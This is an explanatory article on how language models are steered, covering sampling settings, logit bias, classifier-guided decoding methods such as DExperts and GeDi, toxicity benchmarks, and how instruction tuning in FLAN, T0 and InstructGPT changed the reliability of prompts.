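# How Reliably Prompts Steer Instruction-Tuned Language Models

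## Background: how a language model is steered

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A short routine then picks one piece and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats. Chat assistants and coding tools work this way, and their developers want the output to have particular properties, such as being brief or in French. Steering means changing a model's behaviour in a chosen direction without retraining it. Developers at first did much of this by adjusting the probabilities. Once companies began training models to follow written instructions, developers mostly steered them by writing instructions instead, and it became important to know how reliably the models would follow them.

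### From text to probabilities

The pieces of text are tokens: words or parts of words. In English most tokens are whole words, often with the preceding space attached. Other languages break up more finely: Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a German title of 12 words that comes to 27 tokens. A model's vocabulary typically holds tens of thousands of tokens. At every step the network computes a raw score for each of them, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

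pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, exp is the exponential function, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Exponentials are positive, and dividing by their sum makes the results add up to 1.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

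Decoding is the procedure that picks each next token from the probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the resulting text as generic and often repetitive. The usual alternative is sampling, which picks a token at random, with each token's chance equal to its probability. In the three-token example, sampling picks the second token about one time in four. Each chosen token is added to the text from which the network computes the next logits, so one unlikely draw early on can change the rest of the response.

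### Adjusting the probabilities

Temperature is a setting that divides every logit by a number T before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At a temperature of 0.5, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 4, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities flatten to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Temperature scales every logit by the same factor, so it changes the gaps between tokens but never their order. A developer can use it to make output more or less predictable, but not to ask for a particular word or subject.

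Logit bias lets a developer target a particular token. The developer chooses a number, and the software adds it to that token's logit before the softmax. A bias of −1 on the first token in the example changes the logits to 1, 1 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. A bias of b multiplies the ratio of the chosen token's probability to any other token's by exp(b). Here it divides that ratio by 2.72, which makes the first token exactly as likely as the second, while the second stays 2.72 times as likely as the third. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, a reference page for programmers, gives a permitted range of −100 to 100, with the extremes meant to ban or force a token.

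Some settings exclude tokens from sampling altogether, because the vocabulary contains thousands of very unlikely tokens whose combined probability is not negligible. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) works through a case where the implausible tokens share 3% of the probability at each step, which makes a sampler almost certain to draw at least one over 500 tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. But a fixed k doesn't suit text that varies in predictability. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability is on one token, so a k of 50 would keep 49 poor ones. After "The story begins with", the same k might exclude good candidates.

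In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus or top-p sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The number of tokens kept therefore varies with their probabilities. With p at 0.9, the first two tokens of the example suffice (0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91), so the third drops out and the other two rescale to 0.73 and 0.27. With p at 0.6, the first token is enough, so it is always chosen.

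| Setting | First token (logit 2) | Second token (logit 1) | Third token (logit 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Bias of −1 on the first token | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Top-p of 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 |

(Some rows do not add up to exactly 1 because of rounding.)

Software usually applies temperature before truncation, so changing the temperature can change which tokens are removed. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities of the first two tokens add up to only 0.81, so a top-p of 0.9 no longer removes the third. OpenAI recommends changing temperature or top-p, but not both. Several leading commercial models no longer accept these settings.

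### Prompts

Temperature, bias and truncation all act on logits that the network has already computed. A prompt, the text that the user or developer supplies for the model to continue, acts earlier, because the network computes every logit from the prompt and whatever it has generated since. Changing the prompt therefore changes the logits at every step of the response, and can favour a whole manner of writing that no list of token biases could specify.

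How well this works depends on the model's training. A base model has learned only to continue text. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an example from early work with OpenAI's GPT models, in which the prompt asked for a French translation of "The small dog" and the output was "The small dog crossed the road." The output is a reasonable continuation of the text but useless as a reply. A user gets answers from a base model by writing text that an answer is most likely to follow. For example, if the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", then "Charles" and then "Darwin" become probable.

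An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to follow written requests, using examples of requests with suitable responses and often human or automated feedback. It still generates text one token at a time from a probability distribution, but the training has changed which continuations are likely. For example, a request for a translation is now likely to be followed by the translation.

Prompts can also contain worked examples. A few-shot prompt might give three English sentences with their French translations, then a fourth English sentence for the model to translate. An instruction with no examples is called zero-shot. According to Jurafsky and Martin, the examples seem to help mainly by demonstrating the task and the output format. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A prompt therefore has an effect only while its text is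 in the model's input, and it doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

In most commercial applications, both the developer and the user write prompts. The developer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places before the user's messages and that the user normally does not see. It may give the model a role, a tone, or a list of things to avoid. The system prompt for Anthropic's assistant Claude runs to thousands of tokens. For its newer models, OpenAI calls these instructions a "developer message" and says the model should follow them "regardless of messages sent by the user". The model may not always do so, because a system prompt enters the network as tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and any priority it has over the user's words comes from training.

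### Steering as a shift in a distribution

Because sampling is random, a single response is weak evidence that a prompt had any effect. The model might have produced the same response without it. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, therefore define prompt steering in terms of distributions. They take a set of test prompts and a set of scores, each measuring some property of a response, and call the distribution of scores over many responses the model's profile. Steering changes the prompts, which produces a second profile. The model's steerability is how far changes of prompt can move the second profile from the first. The first profile is needed as a baseline because, if a model is already polite in 95% of its responses, a request for politeness can raise that share by at most five percentage points.

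Prompting is one of several ways to steer a model. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a software toolkit that groups steering methods by what they change: the input, the model's parameters or architecture, its internal state while it runs, or the way it produces output. Prompts belong to the first group, and temperature, top-p and logit bias to the last. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the network's internal activations during a run, belongs to the third. The toolkit also counts retraining as steering, which is broader than the definition given at the start. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats training separately and divides the methods that work on a finished model into prompting, changes to internal representations, and decoding.

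Controls also differ in whether they only discourage some outputs or make them impossible, as hard controls do. Top-k and top-p are hard controls because a token outside the kept set has probability zero. Grammar-constrained decoding is also a hard control. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it as restricting the vocabulary at each step to tokens that keep the text valid under a given grammar. Developers use it for structured output, such as a record in JSON, a standard text format for data. It guarantees only the form of the output, so it can ensure that the field for a person's age holds a number, but not that the number is correct.

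A soft control makes outputs less likely without excluding them. Temperature and prompts are both soft controls. The network computes finite logits for any prompt, and the exponential of a finite number is never zero, so no prompt can rule out a token by itself. Small probabilities add up over a long response. If a forbidden token has a one in a thousand chance at each step, it has about a 39% chance of appearing at least once in 500 tokens. A prompt can exclude a token in combination with truncation, by making the token so unlikely that top-p removes it, but the developer does not choose where that happens.

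Logit bias can effectively ban a token. A bias of −100 leaves the first token of the example with a probability below one in 10⁴². But developers usually care about words or meanings rather than individual tokens. OpenAI warns in a help page on the setting that a word with a bias of −100 can still appear with different capitalization or as a sequence of other tokens. If a developer suppresses "pot" in a sentence about making soup, the model may also write "saucepan" instead.

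The terms "soft control" and "hard control" are also used in another sense, which concerns the goal rather than how it is pursued. *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation* (2021) uses soft control to mean directing the mood or topic of a text, and hard control to mean meeting an explicit constraint, such as including a certain word. A prompt that says "include the word *harvest*" pursues a hard goal by soft means, and this combination causes much of the difficulty with prompts.

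### Six questions about reliability

Reliability is how consistently a steering method produces the intended change. Suppose a developer adds the line "Answer in at most fifty words" to a system prompt, and the share of responses within that limit rises from 20% to 90%. The line works, but the developer has to answer six questions to know whether they can depend on it.

1. How large is the intended effect? Here it is 70 percentage points out of a possible 80. Without the figure of 20% for the unsteered model, the 90% would say little.

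2. Does it recur from run to run? A rate of 90% means that the same request sometimes fails. If failures are independent, ten responses in a row all comply only about 35% of the time. Fixing the random draw does not fully remove the variation in a commercial service: OpenAI offers a seed setting, now deprecated, that is meant to make repeated requests return the same result, and states that determinism "is not guaranteed".

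3. Does it survive rewording? "Keep replies to fifty words or fewer" asks for the same thing, and so does the original sentence set as a bullet point. Prompt sensitivity is a change in the output or score when the wording or format changes and the meaning does not. Where it is high, a measured success rate describes one string of characters, and a colleague who tidies the prompt may lose the effect.

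4. Does it have side effects? Shorter answers might also be curter, or leave out a warning that the user needed. Miehling and colleagues, in their account of the toolkit, call such changes trade-offs: behaviours that the method did not target but modified all the same. A test that only counts words will miss them.

5. Does it last through a conversation? The system prompt normally remains in the text at every turn, but after forty exchanges it is a small part of a long sequence, and the user may have asked for things that pull the other way. Instruction drift is the weakening of an instruction's influence as the conversation grows. Tests that consist of a single question and answer cannot detect it.

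6. Does it carry over to another model version? A new version has different parameters, so the same prompt yields different logits. A case that the old version handled correctly and the new one does not is a regression, and prompt migration is the work of rewriting and retesting prompts until the application behaves properly again. Older controls have a version of this problem too. Logit bias refers to tokens by number, and the numbering depends on the model, so a developer who changes models has to look the tokens up again.

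## Steering by changing word probabilities

Between about 2019 and 2021, researchers built many systems that steered a model by changing its next-token probabilities. They often tested these systems by trying to stop a base model, usually OpenAI's GPT-2, from writing toxic text. GPT-2 had learned from web pages, some of them abusive, and had not been trained to follow instructions such as "be civil".

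### Measuring toxic text

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan et al., 2020) introduced what became the standard test for toxic output. Its prompts are the first halves of 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The model writes 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API, a commercial classifier, scores each continuation by the probability that it is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or likely to make people leave a discussion. The test has two measures: the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2's highest scores averaged 0.51, and 48% of the prompts led to at least one toxic continuation.

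The classifier makes mistakes. When the researchers judged 100 GPT-2 texts themselves, they agreed with it 80% of the time. It also tends to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority group, such as "I'm a gay man".

The simplest remedy was a word filter. Gehman and colleagues set the probability of every word on a list of slurs and profanities to zero, but the 48% fell only to 43%. Text can be toxic without containing a listed word. For example, continuing the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" with "her" turns the text towards violence, but it would not be sensible to ban "her".

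### DExperts

That prompt comes from Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, who used two extra language models to detect such words in context. They trained one copy of GPT-2, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the human annotators had marked as toxic. They trained another, the expert, on 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked. At every step the base model, the expert and the anti-expert process the same text, and each computes a logit for every token: z, z⁺ and z⁻. The next token then comes from

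p = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

where the weight α sets the strength of the steering. An example with two tokens and a weight of 1 shows the arithmetic:

| | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 2 | 1 |
| Expert logit | 0.5 | 2 |
| Anti-expert logit | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | −2 | 1.5 |
| New logit | 0 | 2.5 |
| Probability before steering | 73% | 27% |
| Probability after steering | 8% | 92% |

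The first token would have a probability of 32% at a weight of 0.5 and 0.2% at a weight of 2. A weight of 0 restores the base model.

The formula is equivalent to multiplying each token's base probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the token's probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert, and then rescaling. The method needs an expert as well as an anti-expert because both were trained on online comments and so favour the vocabulary of those comments. Dividing their probabilities cancels most of what the two models share and leaves mainly the difference between toxic and harmless comments.

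Using ratios can also boost tokens that are implausible under both the expert and the anti-expert. At a weight of 1, a token with a probability of 0.0002 under the expert and 0.00001 under the anti-expert gets a twentyfold boost. Liu and colleagues therefore apply top-p to the base model's probabilities first, so that steering cannot bring back unlikely tokens. *CoGate* (2026), a paper on generating secure code, points out that a relative signal does not show whether the expert is confident at that step, a weakness that truncation does not fix.

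### Four other designs

For *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.63 billion parameters from scratch on text labelled with control codes, which mostly named the source, such as Wikipedia or Reviews. A user starts the input with one of these codes. After the words "A knife", the Horror code produced a scene with a scream and a spider, while the Reviews code produced praise for a kitchen tool and a rating of 4.0. Control codes work much like prompts, but the developers have to choose them before training. They are also a poor way to avoid unwanted text. Gehman and colleagues found that with the Wikipedia code, 44% of non-toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic continuation.

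*Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) introduced PPLM, which leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and adds a small classifier that reads its internal activations. Before each token, PPLM uses the gradient of the classifier's score to shift the activations in the direction that makes the desired attribute more likely. It repeats this several times, then recomputes the logits. It also keeps the new probabilities close to the original ones, because the text otherwise deteriorates. (Activation steering also shifts activations, but with a vector computed in advance.) On strings designed to provoke racist output, PPLM cut the share of toxic outputs from 63.6% to 4.6%. On three ordinary prompts naming ethnic or religious groups, the share fell from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4% for two prompts, but rose from 8% to 10% for the third.

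*GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses a smaller model, trained with control codes, only to score the base model's candidate tokens. The smaller model runs twice at each step, once with a code for the desired class and once with a code for its opposite. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the text belongs to the desired class if a given token comes next. Suppose the two classes are equally likely so far, and a token has a probability of 0.02 under the non-toxic code and 0.08 under the toxic one. The chance that the text is non-toxic after that token is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.08), or 20%. GeDi multiplies the token's probability under the base model by this figure raised to a chosen power. Two runs of the smaller model cover the entire vocabulary, whereas an ordinary classifier would need a separate run for every candidate token.

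Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, trained a classifier on unfinished texts to estimate the probability that the finished text would have the attribute. FUDGE multiplies the base probability of each of the 200 most likely tokens by that estimate. This helps when a requirement concerns the end of a passage. Yang and Klein had it complete Shakespeare's couplets, where the second line must have ten syllables in the right metre, rhyme with the first and end a sentence. In one case, with three syllables left and a rhyme for "fear" required, it produced "pretty" and then "clear". It met all the conditions in 44% of attempts, compared with none for the unsteered model and 21% for a model fine-tuned on the task. The automatic check was narrow, since Shakespeare's own lines passed it only 45% of the time.

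### How well they worked

Liu and colleagues compared several methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts, with GPT-2 Large as the base model and a weight of 2 for DExperts. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is low when a larger model assigns the text high probability, and diversity by the number of different three-word sequences relative to the length of the text.

| Method | Average highest toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
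|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| PPLM (1,000 prompts only) | 0.520 | 51.8% | 32.6 | 0.86 |
| Expert used alone | 0.485 | 46.4% | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| Further training on non-toxic web text | 0.428 | 36.0% | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts without an expert | 0.352 | 19.1% | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 | 0.84 |

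DExperts cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by three quarters with almost no loss of diversity, but perplexity rose by 27%. Using the expert alone had little effect, which supports the idea that the reduction comes from the contrast between the two extra models.

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared one continuation from each model and judged the DExperts text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse. They found the two equally fluent. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, GPT-2's 52% chance of at least one toxic result in 25 would mean about 3% per continuation, and DExperts' 12.8% would mean about 0.5%. Most pairs that the raters saw therefore probably contained nothing toxic, which would help explain the smaller difference.

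The other rows also need careful reading. GeDi does poorly on perplexity, but Krause and colleagues' own raters scored its text at 3.44 out of 4 for linguistic quality, against 3.23 for the unsteered model. PPLM shows little effect in the table, although Gehman and colleagues had ranked it among the best methods. They had drawn only 10 continuations per prompt for PPLM, because it was slow, and 25 for the others. Drawing fewer continuations lowers any figure that depends on the worst one.

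Scores from different years are even harder to compare, because the classifier changes. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reran every older method for this reason. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) lists PPLM at 0.520, the figure from 2021, beside an unsteered GPT-2 at 0.385. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that PPLM made the model much more toxic.

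The prompt also limited how well steering worked. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues trained an expert on positive film reviews and an anti-expert on negative ones. On neutral prompts, 94% of the steered continuations were positive, up from 50% without steering. On prompts for which all 25 of GPT-2's own continuations had been negative, 36% of the steered continuations were positive.

### Logit bias and banned words

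DExperts could also steer a commercial model, as long as the company returned enough probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned the probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step. Liu and colleagues used these to reduce the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1% for Ada, a version of GPT-3. Most developers used the simpler logit_bias setting, which applies the same bias at every step, regardless of context.

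Choosing the bias took trial and error. In an example for a recipe site, OpenAI reported that a bias of 1 (multiplying the token's odds by about 2.7) often failed to produce the word "microwave", 10 (about 22,000) produced it too often, and 5 (about 148) worked. The bias needed depends on how likely the word already was, which varies from prompt to prompt.

Banning a word can require banning several tokens. The word "time" has one token with a leading space and another without, so a developer has to ban both. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an archived post from the makers of the text game AI Dungeon, describes a case where " Paris" has a probability of 41% and "par" has 13%. Banning " Paris" raises "par" to about 22%, and "par" can be the start of "paris". Even if a developer blocked every spelling, the model could still use synonyms. A ban on "pot" can lead it to write "saucepan",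 and a ban on one insult can lead it to use another.

A ban can also block words it wasn't meant to. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measured this effect on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights. To remove clichés common in machine-written fiction, they gave the first token of each a bias of −100. With 8,000 banned patterns, the rated quality of the writing fell to 28 out of 100, with repetition, misspellings and incoherence. Their alternative lets the model complete a banned phrase, then goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. This removed all the listed phrases without loss of quality, but slowed generation by 69% to 96%. It still matches strings, so it misses clichés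 that are reworded. Bans are better suited to rules about form, such as those for structured output.

Trying to make words more likely can also fail. In *Logit BIAs, increase the odds of a word appearing*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user wanted a text that mentioned several animals. Biasing the tokens did not work, partly because many German words consist of several tokens. Asking for the words in the prompt "works just fine". This is a single anecdote, but the model, text-davinci-003, had already been trained to follow instructions.

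### Costs and later use

These methods had advantages over rewriting a prompt. They worked on models with no training in following instructions, and developers could adjust their strength by changing a number, trading fluency for control fairly smoothly. They could also work with little data and training. Liu and colleagues got DExperts to perform about as well as GeDi with only 650 toxic comments and three minutes of training on one GPU. But Yang and Klein acknowledge that FUDGE, like earlier methods, cannot guarantee the desired attribute in every output.

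The main drawback is that each new attribute needs its own classifier or auxiliary model, or at least labelled examples. A request for a formal, cheerful summary without medical advice might need three. The auxiliary model usually has to use the same tokenizer as the base model, so changing the base model can mean retraining the auxiliary one. For models outside the GPT family, *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* dropped the methods that would have needed retraining. Running extra models also slows generation. On the same hardware, GPT-2 took 0.09 seconds to produce a 20-token continuation, DExperts took 0.33 and PPLM took 25. All of these methods also need access to logits or activations, which a developer has for an open-weight model but often lacks for a commercial one.

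Toxicity also became less pressing once companies trained models to follow instructions and avoid harm. OpenAI's InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) found almost no toxicity in a small Llama model's summaries, even with prompts that encouraged it.

In 2025 and 2026 the approach is still used, mainly in research on open-weight models and often for more specialized tasks. *CoGate* uses an expert to make generated code more secure. *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model* (2025) applies the approach to models including an "uncensored" variant of Llama 2. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) combines it with prompting, asking a model to rewrite a toxic passage while lowering the logits of tokens picked out by a small model trained on toxic text.

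An, Park and colleagues (2026) make the most direct recent comparison with prompting in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. They counted which tokens are typical of a kind of text, such as polite text, and at each step added a fixed bias to the most typical ones among the model's most likely candidates. With Llama 3.1 8B, 85% of the biased outputs matched the requested one of three reading levels, compared with 37% for prompting, which is close to chance. For politeness, biasing scored 77% and prompting 57%, though the biased text had higher perplexity. But the researchers used the base version of Llama, not an instruction-tuned one, which put prompting at a severe disadvantage.

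## Training models to follow written instructions

A base model often continues the text of a request instead of carrying it out. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups trained models further on written instructions to fix this. After this training, a sentence in the prompt could handle some tasks that had previously required a classifier or a second model.

### Prompting before instruction tuning

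OpenAI's GPT-3, introduced in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters. It could translate or answer questions when given a few-shot prompt that fit within 2,048 tokens. Users had to supply the examples and formatting themselves. This made prompt design an engineering skill, as Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) point out in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*.

A bare request often failed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, about other characters. This was a plausible continuation, because assignments often come in lists. Putting the right text before the request could help, but finding that text took effort. Two of the researchers each spent an hour competing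 to find the best prefix.

Prompts often worked for reasons other than their meaning. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) studied the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq" does not follow from "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet". They added different prompt text to each pair of sentences and had the model answer "yes" or "no".

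| Kind of prompt | Added text |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Are we justified in saying that…?" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as…?" |
| Extremely misleading | "Is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Null | None |

When each prompt included 16 solved examples, GPT-3 did about as well with misleading and irrelevant texts as with instructive ones, and clearly worse only with null prompts. Without solved examples, it did little better than chance, even with instructive texts.

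Someone who understands the question "Is this a sports news?" will answer it, and so will do badly at judging whether one sentence follows from the other. GPT-3 still judged whether the sentence followed. The solved examples must have conveyed the task, so the added text was not working as an instruction. GPT-3 did not simply ignore the text, since it did worse with the null prompts. Webson and Pavlick concede that accuracy cannot measure understanding directly, because a person might understand an instruction and still disregard it.

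The answer words mattered more than the question. The researchers trained ALBERT, a small model, on 32 examples with the same sensible question throughout. When they swapped the answer words, so that "no" meant the second sentence did follow from the first, the model's median accuracy was 22 percentage points lower.

### FLAN and T0

Two projects from 2021, FLAN and T0, trained models directly on instructions. The researchers started with many existing public datasets for tasks such as classifying reviews, answering questions and summarizing articles. They rewrote the examples as written requests with the correct responses and trained a model on the whole collection. They then tested the model on types of task they had left out of the training. A model that does well on these has probably learned something general about carrying out requests.

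T0's training data came from more than 60 datasets, with hundreds of handwritten prompts, but included nothing on whether one sentence follows from another. Webson and Pavlick could therefore use the same test on it. With no solved examples, T0 was the only model they tried that did much better than chance. Its sensitivity to the meaning of the prompt depended on its size and training:

- The version with 3 billion parameters did no better with instructive prompts than with misleading or irrelevant ones.
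- The version with 11 billion parameters did better with instructive prompts than with extremely misleading or irrelevant ones, but not than with moderately misleading ones.
- T0++, which also had 11 billion parameters but had trained on more datasets, did better with instructive prompts than with every other kind.

Even T0++ followed the wording only loosely. It scored 78% whether the question was "Are we justified in saying" the second sentence or "Is that grammatically correct?" All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have answered yes every time and scored 52.7%. With an irrelevant remark about Middle English inflections, T0++ still scored 72%. It seems to have inferred the likely task from the format, a pair of sentences followed by a yes-or-no question.

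To test how well this kind of training suited OpenAI's customers, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and had people rate its responses to customers' prompts. Both versions beat the original GPT-3, but only matched GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prefix. They attribute this partly to the choice of tasks. Public datasets favour tasks that software can score easily, such as classification and question answering. Those two made up about 18% of what customers wanted, compared with about 57% for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

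### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in three stages, starting from GPT-3. They used customers' prompts and some that contractors had written. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements.

**Demonstrations.** The contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers asked them to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted, even when the prompt was only the opening of a story. The researchers then trained GPT-3 to reproduce these responses, the same way a base model learns to continue text.

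**A reward model.** For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, each with a better and a worse response. The researchers used these pairs to train a second model, with 6 billion parameters, to give every response a score r. The scores imply a probability that a person would prefer response A to response B:

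P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability that a person prefers A is 73%. If A scores 3, it is 88%. Training adjusts the model so that the responses people preferred get higher scores. The trained model correctly predicted about 70% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were not in its training data. This is close to the limit, since two contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

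**Reinforcement learning.** The model from the first stage then wrote responses to 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored them. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the only aim were a high score, the model could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the first-stage model:

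reward = r − β · log(P_new / P_old)

P_new and P_old are the probabilities of the response under the current model and the first-stage model. With β at 0.02, a response that has become 1,000 times as likely loses 0.02 × ln(1,000), or about 0.14 points. In tests on the smaller models, human ratings were best when β was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor when there was no penalty or β was 2.

InstructGPT needed the reward model only during training, whereas GeDi had to run its second model at every step of text generation. The reward model also covered more than a single attribute such as toxicity, because the contractors had judged how well each response fulfilled the request in its prompt. The final training of the largest model took only 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original training of GPT-3.

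### What people preferred

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had a few-shot prefix. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3, so for these customers' prompts, training a model to follow instructions improved its responses more than making it over 100 times larger did.

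The test had two possible biases. The contractors who rated the responses had also supplied the training data, so the model might have learned their particular tastes. But contractors who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT about as often. The prompts also came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, who might have written in a style that suited it. Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results were similar.

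InstructGPT also followed explicit limits, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", more often than GPT-3. It followed some instructions in French and answered questions about computer code, although both were rare in its training. But it sometimes replied in English to a request in another language, and it did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

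### Politeness on request

Ouyang and colleagues also ran InstructGPT on RealToxicityPrompts, the test researchers had used for DExperts and similar methods. They tried each prompt alone, with a request to be respectful, and with a request to be biased. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 for the largest models.

| Model | No request | Request to be respectful | Request to be biased |
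|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.231 | 0.233 | 0.285 |
| InstructGPT | 0.234 | 0.196 | 0.400 |

Without a request to be respectful or biased, InstructGPT was as toxic as GPT-3. The request to be respectful made no difference to GPT-3 but lowered InstructGPT's toxicity score by 16%. The request to be biased raised InstructGPT's score by 71%, an absolute increase three times as large as GPT-3's. The gap in scores between the two requests was about four times as wide for InstructGPT, so training it to follow instructions had strengthened the prompt's effect in both directions. Human raters confirmed that InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful request and about the same without it.

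A developer could now reduce toxicity by adding a sentence to the prompt, without accessing the logits or training an expert model. The 16% fall can't be compared directly with the larger reduction that DExperts achieved, because the two tests used different measures and InstructGPT's included a larger share of toxic prompts.

The request to be respectful made InstructGPT score as more biased on another test, CrowS-Pairs, which compares the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences designed to reveal social bias. A model scores 1 if it gives both sentences equal probability and 0 if it gives all the probability to one of them, so a lower score counts as more bias. With the request, InstructGPT's score fell from 0.41 to 0.24. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the request made the model more certain of its choices, whether or not they matched a stereotype.

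Another instruction had opposite effects on two versions of InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the researchers told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were completely certain. In the version trained only on the three stages described above, the share of true answers rose from 76% to 94%, but the share that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 59%. In the standard version, which had also continued to train on ordinary text during the third stage, the share of true answers fell from 71% to 61%. Although the two versions had the same size and the same human feedback, a developer could not have assumed that an instruction tested on one would work on the other.

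### What the training cost

The standard version of InstructGPT also trained on ordinary text because reinforcement learning had weakened other abilities. Without the extra text, InstructGPT scored 24.2 for translating French into English on a common scale, compared with GPT-3's 38.9. Adding the text raised its score to 34.3. On DROP, a test of reading and arithmetic, GPT-3 scored 27.5, while InstructGPT scored 13.1 without the extra text and 15.2 with it.

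Instruction tuning can also make a model's output less varied. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They used 22 tasks, each with many correct answers, and sampled 100 responses per task. The table shows how many different correct answers the models gave on average.

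| Model | Description only | Three examples only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.8 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Instruction-tuned | 11.7 | 21.5 | 20.7 |

When the prompt only described the task, fewer than 20% of the base models' responses were correct. The tuned models were correct more than 70% of the time but often repeated the same answers. Gemma's tuned version gave about six different correct answers in 100 attempts. When the prompt included examples, the base models gave about twice as many different correct answers as the tuned ones. A base model prompted with examples may therefore work better for generating many story ideas or varied test data.

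Raising the temperature recovers some variety, but has less effect when the probabilities are very uneven. If two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, a temperature of 2 changes them only to 91% and 9%.

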